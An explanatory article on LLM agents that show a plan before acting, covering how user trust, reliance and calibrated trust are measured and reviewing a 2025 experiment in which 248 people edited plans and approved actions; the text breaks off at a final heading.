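# User trust and team performance with LLM assistants that plan before they act

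## How an assistant that plans before it acts works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to requests. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model also uses software tools to act, for example by searching a calendar, filling in a web form or sending a message. Some agents choose each action as they go. Others write a full plan and show it to the user before they start work, an approach researchers call plan-then-execute.

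In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an error in a chat often remains text, while the same error in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer. A plan gives the user something to read before the assistant acts.

### From a request to a result

Take an invented request: "Move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon, and tell Maria I can make Tuesday's meeting after all." The agent has access to the user's calendar, the dental practice's booking system and a messaging service. From this goal a plan-then-execute agent might write:

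1. Look up Tuesday's dentist appointment in the calendar.
2. Get the practice's free times for Thursday afternoon.
3. Move the appointment to the earliest of those times.
4. Send Maria a message that the user will attend Tuesday's meeting.

This is a plan: an ordered list of steps in ordinary language. So far nothing has changed in the calendar or anywhere else. To carry out step 3, the agent has to turn the sentence into an action, that is, one call to a tool with a value for each of the tool's parameters:

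`move_appointment(booking="48213", date="2026-11-12", time="14:30")`

The booking system runs the call and returns a result, such as a confirmation for 14:30 on Thursday 12 November, and the agent goes on to step 4.

Even when the plan is good, the agent can make a mistake when it turns a step into an action. For example, it might book an appointment for 19 November instead of 12 November. A user who approved the plan would not have seen the date, because the plan only included the step of booking the appointment.

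The plan's format also affects what the agent does. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an agent whose plans have up to three levels, so step 3 can have sub-steps 3.1 and 3.1.1. The agent turns each top-level step, together with its sub-steps, into exactly one action. If the plan above had a single step reading "move the appointment and tell Maria", an agent of this kind might make only one of the two calls. A reader who didn't know the rule would see nothing wrong with that step.

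### Planning first, or choosing each step after the last

The main alternative to planning first is a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent reasons in writing about what to do next, acts by calling a tool, observes the result, and repeats. The model produces each new thought and action from the full record of its earlier thoughts, actions and observations. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) calls ReAct the predominant way of building agents.

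Given the dentist request, a ReAct agent would open the calendar, find the appointment, and only then decide to look at the booking system. If Thursday afternoon were full, it could try Thursday morning or ask the user. A plan-then-execute agent would have to plan again, because the third step of its plan would no longer make sense. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), ReAct adapts to what the tools return, but it is short-sighted, can get stuck in loops and costs more because each call to the model includes the whole history. Planning first costs less and lets independent steps run in parallel, but the plans are brittle. The guide recommends planning first for well-defined tasks with known tools, and ReAct for exploratory ones. However, a task that seems well-defined at the start, such as moving an appointment, may still require a new plan if the requested time is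 full.

The plan shows the user every step in advance, including the message to Maria, so a user who would rather tell her in person can object before the agent acts. With ReAct, the user sees the message only when the agent is about to send it, or after the agent has sent it if it does not stop to ask.

But the plan is only a rough preview. It cannot include the time 14:30, because the agent has not yet seen the free slots. Chen and colleagues note that permission prompts can also appear after the agent has formed its plan, and that a tool's state may become visible only after a call to it succeeds. An agent that stops for approval before each action can show the exact parameters and the result that led to them, but little beyond the next action.

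Many systems mix the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a hybrid that plans at a high level and runs a ReAct loop inside each step. In the plan-first approach described in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, a ReAct-style agent also carries out each subtask. One step in such a plan may involve a dozen actions that the user never saw listed, whereas the agent of He and colleagues takes one action per step. They argue that findings about their agent can extend to agents that plan as they go, because planning and execution are representative stages of how LLM agents work. This argument is reasonable but needs evidence from those other agents.

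### Where the user can step in

In studies of these systems, user involvement means that the user can edit the plan, or approve, correct or replace actions while the agent works. He and colleagues built an interface that allows most forms of this involvement.

The earliest opportunity is the plan itself. Their users could rewrite a step, add one, delete one, or split one step into two. In the dentist example a user might change "the earliest of those times" to "a time after three", or strike out the message to Maria. (The research systems Magentic-UI and Cocoa go further and have user and agent work on the plan together.)

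Once execution starts, the agent shows the user each proposed action as a card. The user can approve it or write feedback in plain words ("no, the 12th"), and the agent then proposes a new action based on the feedback. Users can also choose the action themselves by picking a tool from a list and filling in its parameters by hand. This last option demands the most of users, who have to know which tools exist and what values they need.

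After an action has run, the user can check the result and either move on or give feedback and have the agent try the step again. He and colleagues ran their agent in a simulation, where retrying a step had no effect on real bookings or people. Outside a simulation, this last check is weaker because some actions can't be undone. A user can usually move a wrong appointment, but can't take back a message the recipient has already read.

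Current products offer similar controls. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent in the Chrome browser. The user types a task, reviews the plan that Gemini proposes and clicks "Start Task" if it is correct. Google asks users to check that Gemini has understood the request, the open page and their personal information. During the task, the agent is meant to seek confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications and scheduling events, which would cover both parts of the dentist request. It may ask the user to take over to make a payment or accept terms of service. Google says only that Gemini "aims to ask", and that the safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk.

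Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it reads files and writes a proposal without editing the user's source code. The user can approve the plan, send it back for more work, or edit it in a text editor. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who approves the plan can then review each edit individually or let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews the actions instead. In auto mode, the plan may be the last thing the user looks at closely before the work is done, in which case the result depends a good deal on how well they read it.

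### The case for showing a plan

He and colleagues give three reasons for separating planning from execution. Dividing the task into clear stages should make it easier to follow and so reduce the user's mental load. A plan at the start should give the user a view of the whole task, which makes it easier to intervene in later steps. The third reason is generality, discussed above, which matters more to researchers than to users.

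They also draw on earlier work about algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on an automated system they know to be imperfect. They interpret that work as showing that people overcome this reluctance when they can modify the system's output. This is a reason to expect that editable plans will make people more willing to use an agent. But people may not edit the right things, and feeling in control could even make them more likely to accept a bad plan.

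Product makers stress early correction. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) present the plan mode of Google's command-line programming agent as a way to investigate a problem without the risk of accidental changes. Before proposing anything, the agent can also ask the user for information it might otherwise have guessed. A wrong assumption is easiest to correct before other work depends on it, but someone has to notice it.

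### LLM-Modulo, and who does the checking

A more demanding answer to bad plans came from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a given state to a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs are good at suggesting plans but bad at producing correct ones and at recognising them. Only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model they tested, ran without errors and reached the goal. They proposed using the model to suggest plans and something else to judge them.

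The LLM-Modulo framework is a loop. The model drafts a plan, and a set of outside critics reviews it. "Hard" critics check correctness by testing whether each action is possible when its turn comes, whether the timing works, and whether there are enough resources. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller gathers the objections and sends them back to the model, which drafts again. The plan goes to the user or to execution only when every hard critic has passed it. "Soft" critics, which may be LLMs, can comment on style and preference.

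The hard critics must be sound, meaning they never pass an invalid plan. One such critic is VAL, a program that checks a plan against a formal description of the available actions and the goal. With feedback from VAL, success on Blocks World, a set of block-stacking puzzles, rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached only about 10% on a version with disguised names for the actions and objects. Even there, any plan the system returned was valid according to the formal description, though it often returned none.

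The claim that LLMs cannot plan is out of date for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The argument for using a checker holds up better, because an LLM's plan still carries no guarantee of being correct. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the checker VAL and threw out those that failed.

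Everyday requests, however, seldom come with the formal description that a program like VAL needs. Software could check that the new appointment falls on a Thursday afternoon and doesn't clash with anything else in the calendar, but it could hardly check whether the user would mind a 17:30 slot or whether Maria still needs to be told.

He and colleagues suggest filling this gap with humans, who can act as the sound planners and improve the model's draft plans before the agent carries them out. The idea is attractive because users know best what they want. But an ordinary user is very different from a formal critic, and the original proposal gives reasons for doubt. Kambhampati and colleagues allow "expert humans in the loop" to test plans, but ask end users only to help specify the problem. They deliberately keep people out of the repeated cycle of prompting and correction, partly because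 it would take too much of their time. They also worry about a Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's cues. A person who already knows the answer can similarly steer the model towards it and then credit the model with finding it.

They also warn that plans from LLMs "may look reasonable to the lay user" and still fail in execution. A sound critic rejects such a plan however well it reads, but a person skimming four lines about a dentist may not, and nothing in the interface ensures that they will. The idea that users can check plans is therefore an assumption, which He and colleagues later tested with 248 people and others have since tested in different settings.

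The research addresses three questions. The first is whether users trust correct plans and distrust wrong ones. The second is how their trust changes after the agent makes a mistake, and whether it recovers with experience. The third is whether seeing and editing the plan leads to a better result than the agent or the user would have reached alone.

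## What trust, reliance and calibrated trust mean and how they are measured

Most researchers who study whether people trust the right plans define and measure trust as in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See described trust in automation as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person then does. For example, a user trusts an assistant if they expect it to book the right dentist appointment, and relies on it when they approve the booking.

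Users who trust a system often rely on it too, but not always. Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments, that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed an AI system's advice. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

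Overreliance means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In human-factors research, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew a similar distinction in 1997 between the "misuse" of automation, which is depending on it too much, and its "disuse", which is neglecting it when it would help.

### Less trust, but no less reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and reliance in the same people. In the study, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited two texts of about 300 words that an LLM had written about research papers on Mars missions. One text compared four papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could ask the LLM questions while they worked.

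For one text, they used an ordinary interface that linked the LLM's answers to passages in the papers. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits each answer into separate claims and matches them to claims in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows relevant points the answer left out.

After each task, participants rated their trust in the LLM from 1 to 7. The average was 4.22 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference (t(25) = 2.61, p = 0.015, d = 0.44).

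The researchers measured reliance by how much of the LLM's draft survived the editing:

`reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)`

Before counting words, the researchers removed common ones such as "the" and treated different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance, while someone who replaced 27 words out of 100 would score 0.73. The average score was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.313). Participants trusted the LLM less with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text.

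Time probably explains part of this, because correcting a draft means going back to the papers, which takes longer than doubting it. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system responded slowly, and over half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance. The researchers had excluded another 12 who finished the study, for example because they rushed or because the system was too slow for them. The measure also counts edits but not checking, so it treats one participant as fully reliant who changed nothing but asked the LLM several questions to verify its answers. The experiment also tested an LLM that answered questions about papers, not one that carried out plans.

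Reliance can also change while stated trust stays much the same. He, Hemmer and colleagues (*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, 2025) asked 233 people to check factual claims with advice from an AI system. One group judged each claim as a whole and then saw the AI's advice along with its intermediate steps. Their final answers matched the advice 83% of the time. Another group worked through the steps themselves and rated how useful each document was. Their final answers matched the advice 72% of the time. Scores on the four trust scales did not differ significantly across the experiment's groups.

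### Trust in the agent, the plan and the result

Participants in the PaperTrail study answered questions about the LLM in general, while the edits concerned one draft. This is another reason the answers and the edits might not change together. With an agent that plans and then acts, it helps to ask separately about trust in the agent, in this plan and in this result.

A user may think highly of the assistant but distrust today's plan because it leaves out the message to Maria. The user may also find the plan fine but rightly distrust the result because the confirmation shows the wrong date, 19 November. A single rating of the assistant would not show either judgement.

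In the plan-then-execute experiment, He and colleagues measured trust at three points. Once the plan was final, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that it could lead to a correct outcome. After execution, they answered a similar question about the execution process. After all six tasks, they filled in a questionnaire about the assistant as a whole. People with a general tendency to trust automation gave the assistant higher ratings but were slightly worse at judging which results were correct.

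### Calibrated trust

More trust is only better if the agent deserves it. Calibrated trust means trusting what is correct and distrusting what is not. He and colleagues turned this into a score for each plan:

`CT_plan = I(trust = yes and plan quality = 5) + I(trust = no and plan quality < 5)`

The symbol I stands for an indicator, which is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. At most one of the two statements can be true, so each plan earns either one point or none. A user gets the point for trusting a plan with the top rating of 5 or for distrusting a plan with a lower rating. The score for results works the same way:

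`CT_result = I(trust = yes and result correct) + I(trust = no and result wrong)`

Averaging over several plans or results gives a number between 0 and 1. It looks like a mark on a test, but it can mislead. Suppose four users each read ten plans, of which five are good and five are flawed:

| User | Good plans trusted | Flawed plans trusted | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 |
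| Trusts nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 |
| Trusting, catches some flaws | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.7 |
| Suspicious, accepts few plans | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.7 |

The user who trusts every plan and the user who trusts none both get five points without needing to read the plans, the first from the good plans and the second from the flawed ones. The two users who score 0.7 can partly tell good plans from flawed ones, but one trusts three flawed plans and the other rejects three good ones. Only the separate rates of trusting good and flawed plans show which problem a user has.

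The score also depends on the share of good plans. A user who always trusts gets a score equal to that share, which is 0.5 here but would be 0.9 if nine of the ten plans were good. A careful reader who scored 0.8 on that second set would do worse than someone who approved every plan unread. In the experiment by He and colleagues, three of the six original plans were flawed, so always trusting them would score 0.5. The participants' average for plans was also 0.50, which could come from blanket trust, blanket distrust or guessing. Telling these apart requires the rates for each task.

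Combined scores for behaviour can likewise improve without people getting better at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

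A score for calibrated trust also depends on who judges the plan's quality. He and colleagues gave a 5 to plans that covered the whole request with every necessary detail, a 4 to plans with missing or wrong details, and a 1 to plans that failed to cover the request. The formula treats every rating below 5 alike, so distrust counts as correct whether a plan lacks one detail or fails to cover the request.

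Another problem is that participants judged whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers marked their answers against the quality of the plan's text. In a credit-card task, the plan was rated only 3, so users who trusted it got no point even when the task succeeded. The agent working alone got the correct result in that task 78% of the time. In a travel task, the plan was rated 5, so users who trusted it got the point, but the agent alone succeeded only 6% of the time because it tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. The plan score is therefore better evidence of whether people notice defects in a plan than of whether they can predict how the task will end.

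### Appropriate reliance, and why it needs a first answer

For behaviour, the corresponding idea is appropriate reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. Their way of measuring it needs three pieces of information about each case: the person's own first answer, the AI's advice, and the person's final answer. From these they calculate two ratios, whose terms *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

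- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks at cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person's final answer was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks at cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the right answer.

For example, a person answers 20 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answers, and then answers again. On eight questions the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. The person switched on six of them, so RAIR is 6/8, or 0.75. On four questions the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The person kept the right answer on only one, so RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. A low RAIR is a sign of underreliance and a low RSR is a sign of overreliance, so this person uses correct advice well but accepts wrong advice too often.

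Neither ratio includes the other eight questions, on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such agreement does not clearly show that the person relied on the system. If both gave the same wrong answer, the simpler method that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view would record overreliance, because it compares only the advice with the final answer. But the person might have made the same mistake without the AI.

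Researchers also disagree about what makes reliance appropriate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define it as relying on a system where it is "more accurate than humans". If an agent is right nine times out of ten and the user cannot tell when it is wrong, accepting everything may be the user's best policy. Raees and Papangelis would still not call this appropriate reliance, because the user is only complying, without distinguishing good advice from bad.

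The two ratios do not transfer directly to an agent that drafts the plan, because the user reads the agent's proposal first and gives no independent answer to compare it with. If the user accepts a flawed plan, nobody knows whether they would have planned the task correctly alone. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, by contrast, people answered before they saw the advice.

Researchers could ask people to write their own plan before they see the agent's, but this removes much of the agent's help, and people who have just planned a task themselves may read the agent's plan more critically. Researchers could instead ask a separate group to plan without the agent. That would show how well people do on average, but not what a particular user would have done with a particular task.

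Plans also rarely have a single right answer. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, some participants could judge each step before they saw the AI's verdict, because each step was a true or false statement. A plan step such as "Get the practice's free times for Thursday" is not true or false. Two quite different plans can both work, and a user can repair one flaw while adding another. Studies of planning agents therefore mostly have to use simpler counts, such as how often users accept flawed plans and how often they reject or spoil good ones. These counts measure what users did with the plan, but not whether the agent changed their minds.

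### What the instruments miss

Trust questionnaires combine several questions into one score, so the wording of any one question matters less. The questionnaire used by He and colleagues covers the system's reliability, how understandable it is, the intentions of its developers and trust in general. But participants filled it in only once, after six tasks with good and bad plans, so a middling score could mean moderate trust throughout, or high trust in some plans and none in others.

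A yes-or-no question about each plan solves that problem and makes it possible to use the calibration formulas. But it records the same "yes" from a user who is just over half convinced and one who is certain. Users may also lose nothing by answering "yes". He and colleagues paid a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but none for a correct answer to the trust question. The question itself may also prompt people to look for problems they would have missed in everyday use.

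Confidence ratings capture degrees of confidence, but it is not always clear what people are confident about. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own edits and in the final text. In the plan-then-execute experiment, participants rated their confidence in the planning and execution stages, and those who could edit plans were less confident in the planning. Their lower confidence might reflect healthy doubt about the agent's draft or worry about their own edits to it.

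Edits and overrides are behaviour, so they come closest to measuring reliance. In the study by He and colleagues, participants deleted steps from plans 394 times and replaced the agent's proposed action with their own 445 times. These totals don't show whether the deleted steps were wrong or the new actions were right, so researchers also have to check the outcomes. An unedited plan is even harder to interpret, because the user may have read every line and agreed, or may have hardly looked. One participant who found planning difficult explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Of the 248 participants, 127 could not edit the plan, so the experiment could measure their trust in it but not whether they chose to rely on it.

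Researchers can learn more by planting errors and recording how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot with plausible mistakes hidden in its answers. Participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the planted mistakes influenced the final answers, and logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They argue that final answers alone don't show whether someone considered the advice and made a reasoned choice or simply complied.

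Participants who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions at the start and copy whole sections with little editing. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and changed text after pasting it. These are correlations, and they come from a chatbot that gives answers to copy. With an agent's plan, there may be nothing to paste, and a user who reads every step before clicking "approve" can leave much the same log as one who approves without reading.

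## The 2025 experiment on editing plans and approving actions

He and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge an agent's plans better, and get better results, when they can change what the agent is about to do. They presented their experiment in 2025 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Some participants could edit the plan and others could not. Some could approve or correct each action and others could not. Combining the two gave four groups:

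- The automatic group (63 people) read the plan, and the agent then carried it out alone.
- The approve-only group (64 people) could not change the plan, but could approve, correct or replace each action.
- The edit-only group (61 people) could change the plan, and the agent then carried it out alone.
- The edit-and-approve group (60 people) could do both.

The experiment tests only whether control over the plan and the actions makes a difference. All four groups saw the plan, so the experiment can't show what happens when people don't see one. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in a general-purpose agent, nevertheless cites it as evidence for the importance of "plan visibility".

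The researchers expected editing to improve people's judgement of plans, because looking for mistakes to fix, as programmers do when debugging, should make people more critical. They expected approving actions to improve people's judgement of results in the same way. They also expected each kind of involvement to produce more correct results. The data did not support any of these four hypotheses, although some tasks showed clear positive or negative effects.

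### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. They kept 248, just above the 244 they had calculated they needed to detect a moderate effect. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, as well as four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only people who could edit could be excluded for low-quality plans, because just one of the six original plans counted as low-quality. This exclusion therefore makes editing look slightly better than it was.

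The agent worked in a simulation and ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Another model from the same family solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks.

A tutorial explained the plan format and took participants through a practice task of checking a bank balance. Participants who could edit the plan could also open a list of the agent's tools and the values each tool needs. Nobody could change the plan once the agent had started work.

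The requests came from UltraTool, a dataset for testing how LLMs plan and use tools. In a pilot study, nine people rated how risky it would be to rely on the agent in ten candidate tasks. The researchers then picked three tasks from the riskier half and three from the safer half. Every participant did all six in random order, starting from the same six plans:

| Task | Risk | Flaw in the original plan | Plan rating |
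|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make two currency trades | High | One step contains both trades | 2 |
| 2. Check a credit-card debt, pay it and check upcoming bills | High | No step to look up the full card number | 3 |
| 3. Book a TV repair | High | The last step matches none of the tools | 3 |
| 4. Set a weekday alarm, with a different time on Thursday | Low | None | 5 |
| 5. Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | Low | None | 5 |
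| 6. Plan a week in Japan and book hotels | Low | None | 5 |

On the five-point scale, a 2 means the plan covers the request but breaks the format rules. A 3 means at least one step doesn't match the action in the researchers' own solution. The researchers used the same scale to rate every plan participants had edited.

They measured success in two ways. The strict measure requires the agent's actions to match their solution exactly. The lenient measure requires a correct result but allows harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search. The success rates below use the lenient measure unless otherwise noted.

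### The missing currency trade

In task 1, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, the agent's plan looked like this:

1. Log in to user account
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions
   - 2.1 Buy euros (purchase amount: 10,000)
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars (sell amount: 5,000)

Both trades are in the plan, with the right amounts. But because this agent takes only one action per top-level step, two steps gave it only two actions. It used the first to log in and the second to buy the euros:

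`buy_currency(sourceCurrency=USD, targetCurrency=EUR, amount=10000)`

It never sold the dollars. To prevent this, a participant had to split step 2 to make the sale a separate step. The editing screen had a "Split step" button for this.

Nobody in the two groups that could not edit the plan got a correct result. This is weak evidence of how carefully they checked, because the plan did not allow a third action. Someone in the approve-only group who noticed the problem could replace the purchase with the sale, but could not include both.

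Among people who could edit the plan, the success rate was 0.10 in one group and 0.13 in the other, or about 14 people out of 121. This is a statistically significant improvement on zero, but nearly nine in ten people still failed to get both trades made.

The plan in Task 1 is wrong only because of the one-action rule, which participants had just learned in the tutorial. The task therefore tests whether people remember and apply that rule at least as much as whether they can judge a plan, so those who got it wrong may not have been careless.

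He and colleagues suggest showing each step of the plan alongside the action the agent is expected to take. Users in task 1 would then have seen a single purchase beside a step describing two trades. The experiment did not test this design.

### Trust in flawed and perfect plans

Participants earn a point on the calibrated-trust score for trusting a top-rated plan or distrusting any other plan. Nobody in the automatic group changed the plans, so the share of people who trusted each plan can be calculated from its score. A score of 0.11 for a flawed plan means that 11% distrusted it and 89% trusted it. For a perfect plan, the score is the share of people who trusted it.

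| Automatic group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| Calibrated-trust score | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| People who trusted the plan | 89% | 79% | 90% | 94% | 87% | 81% |
| Correct results | 0% | 78% | 44% | 95% | 98% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the perfect plans 87% of the time. In the approve-only group, which read the same unedited plans, the averages were 89% for the flawed plans and 87% for the perfect ones.

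The average score of 0.50 for plans therefore came from participants trusting nearly every plan. About one answer in eight was "no", but participants gave that answer for good and bad plans alike.

Across all four groups, the correlation between trusting a plan and the plan's rating was only 0.056. He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.723 between the plan's rating and the calibrated-trust score, which they take to mean that users calibrate their trust when the plan is good. But this high correlation follows almost automatically from how the score is calculated. Someone who trusts every plan gets a point for each top-rated plan and none for the others, so their score rises with plan quality even if they never notice how good a plan is.

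The ratings are a poor guide to how a task will end, so the success rates in the table are another check on people's judgement. People trusted the plan 89% and 81% of the time in the two tasks where the agent almost always failed (1 and 6), and 94% and 87% of the time in the two where it almost always succeeded (4 and 5). On average, trust was only about five percentage points higher when the agent almost always succeeded, a slightly larger gap than before.

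Being able to edit the plan did not improve the average score, which was 0.51 in the automatic group and 0.50 in each of the other three. The only significant difference was in task 4, where people who could edit the plan scored lower (0.80 and 0.90) than those who could not (0.94 and 0.97). A likely reason is that some of them made a good plan worse and then trusted their own version.

People were better at judging results. Trusting every result would have given the automatic group a score of 0.54, equal to its success rate, but it scored 0.66. In task 1, 89% of this group trusted the plan, but only 52% trusted the execution. Some people evidently noticed that a trade was missing, or at least became suspicious. The result was wrong for everyone in the group, yet about half accepted it.

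Approving the actions did not significantly affect this judgement, and scores were between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups. On the questionnaire after the last task, participants rated their trust in the assistant slightly above the middle of the scale, with no significant difference between groups. People who said they had more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results (r = −0.195), but they trusted the assistant more.

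### What editing did to the results

The success rates for each task show why the overall results are hard to summarise:

| Task | Automatic | Approve only | Edit only | Edit and approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3. TV repair | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Alarm | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Flights | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
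| 6. Japan trip | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The groups' averages do not differ significantly. The group that edited plans and approved actions did best, averaging only two percentage points more than people who left everything to the agent.

Editing helped in task 1, where the original plan could not work. It hurt in task 4, where the original plan was already correct: success was 0.95 in the automatic group but 0.75 and 0.82 in the two groups that could edit. Editing also significantly lowered plan ratings in tasks 3, 5 and 6, but it did not significantly lower success. Averaged over all tasks, the original plans were rated 3.8, and the plans in the two editing groups were rated 3.6 and 3.7.

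The wording of the alarm plan may have led users to change it. The first step was headed "Set the alarm for every day", which sounds wrong because the user wanted an alarm only on weekdays. A line underneath gave the correct days, Monday to Friday. Correcting the heading would do no harm, but a user tidying up the lines below it could easily remove a time or a day that the agent needed.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They most often deleted steps, more than three times per person, although the researchers' corrections included a deletion only in task 3. They also added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". The small sub-steps contain the values that the agent puts into its actions, though they may look like clutter to a reader. Some participants asked for an undo function, which the editor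 lacked.

### What approving actions did to the results

The clearest benefit of approving actions came in task 6. The user wanted a week in Japan with seven sights and activities, including a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October. According to the plan, the agent would show the user several routes and ask them to pick one. When the agent worked alone, it usually picked route 1 itself, although only route 2 matched the request. The wrong route also affected the hotel booking.

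People who approved each action could stop this, and some did. Their success rate was 0.23 with the original plan and 0.22 when they could also edit it, significantly higher than the 0.06 and 0.03 in the groups where the agent worked alone. Still, more than three-quarters of the people who could step in got an incorrect result. To catch the error, they had to compare the proposed itinerary with a long request, and He and colleagues note that not everyone noticed the conflict.

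Approving actions did not help in this way elsewhere. When the plan was fixed, success in tasks 2 to 5 was between two and seven percentage points lower with approval than without it. None of these differences was significant, so they may be due to chance.

This could be partly because people did more than approve actions. Of the 124 who could change actions, 114 did so at least once. They replaced the agent's actions with their own much more often than they gave it feedback in words (254 times), even though replacing an action requires more knowledge of the tools.

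Some of this extra activity was harmless. In the TV repair task, when the plan was fixed, approving actions lowered the share of exact matches with the researchers' solution from 0.44 to 0.12, but the share of correct results barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.42. The automatic group had the highest average share of exact matches of the four groups, 0.53, while the others scored between 0.46 and 0.48.

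### More work and less confidence

Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Editing plans had a significant effect on mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Approving actions had a significant effect on effort and on how well people thought they had done. Overall, being involved in planning and execution made the work feel more demanding. The edit-and-approve group took longer, and the researchers paid its members for an extra ten minutes.

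Editing plans lowered people's confidence in the planning, and approving actions lowered their confidence in the execution. People in the automatic group had seen less of what could go wrong and were the most confident in both, although their results were about average.

Most participants still liked the assistant, and more than 80% of the comments were positive. The participant who had kept most of the default plans because they looked fine later realised that a couple needed more work. This participant would have preferred to "plan, test, observe" and then return to the plan, but the experiment did not allow it.

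These findings on workload and confidence are among the most secure in the study, because the researchers assigned people to the groups and the findings don't depend on anyone's rating of a plan. However, people used an unfamiliar interface for about half an hour, and practice might reduce the effort.

### When a top-rated plan still failed

Across all groups, 235 of the 717 plans with the top rating of 5 led to a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. In the remaining 2.6%, it chose the wrong tool.

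At least 70% of the 235 failures came from one task, the Japan trip, so they are weak evidence of a general problem with carrying out plans. The trip accounts for about 108 failures in the two groups that could not edit plans, and the ratings and success rates in the other two groups imply at least 60 more. In the alarm and flight tasks, which also had perfect plans, the groups that could not edit succeeded about 93% of the time.

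The same imbalance affects the comparison between plans of different quality. He and colleagues report success rates of 1.8% for plans rated 1 or 2, 59% for plans rated 3 or 4, and about 67% for plans rated 5. The low figure mostly reflects the currency task, where the original plan could not work. The gap between 59% and 67% depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the credit-card task often succeeded with a medium plan and the Japan trip often failed with a perfect one. Better plans may well lead to better results, but six tasks are too few to say by how much.

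### How well the conclusions hold up

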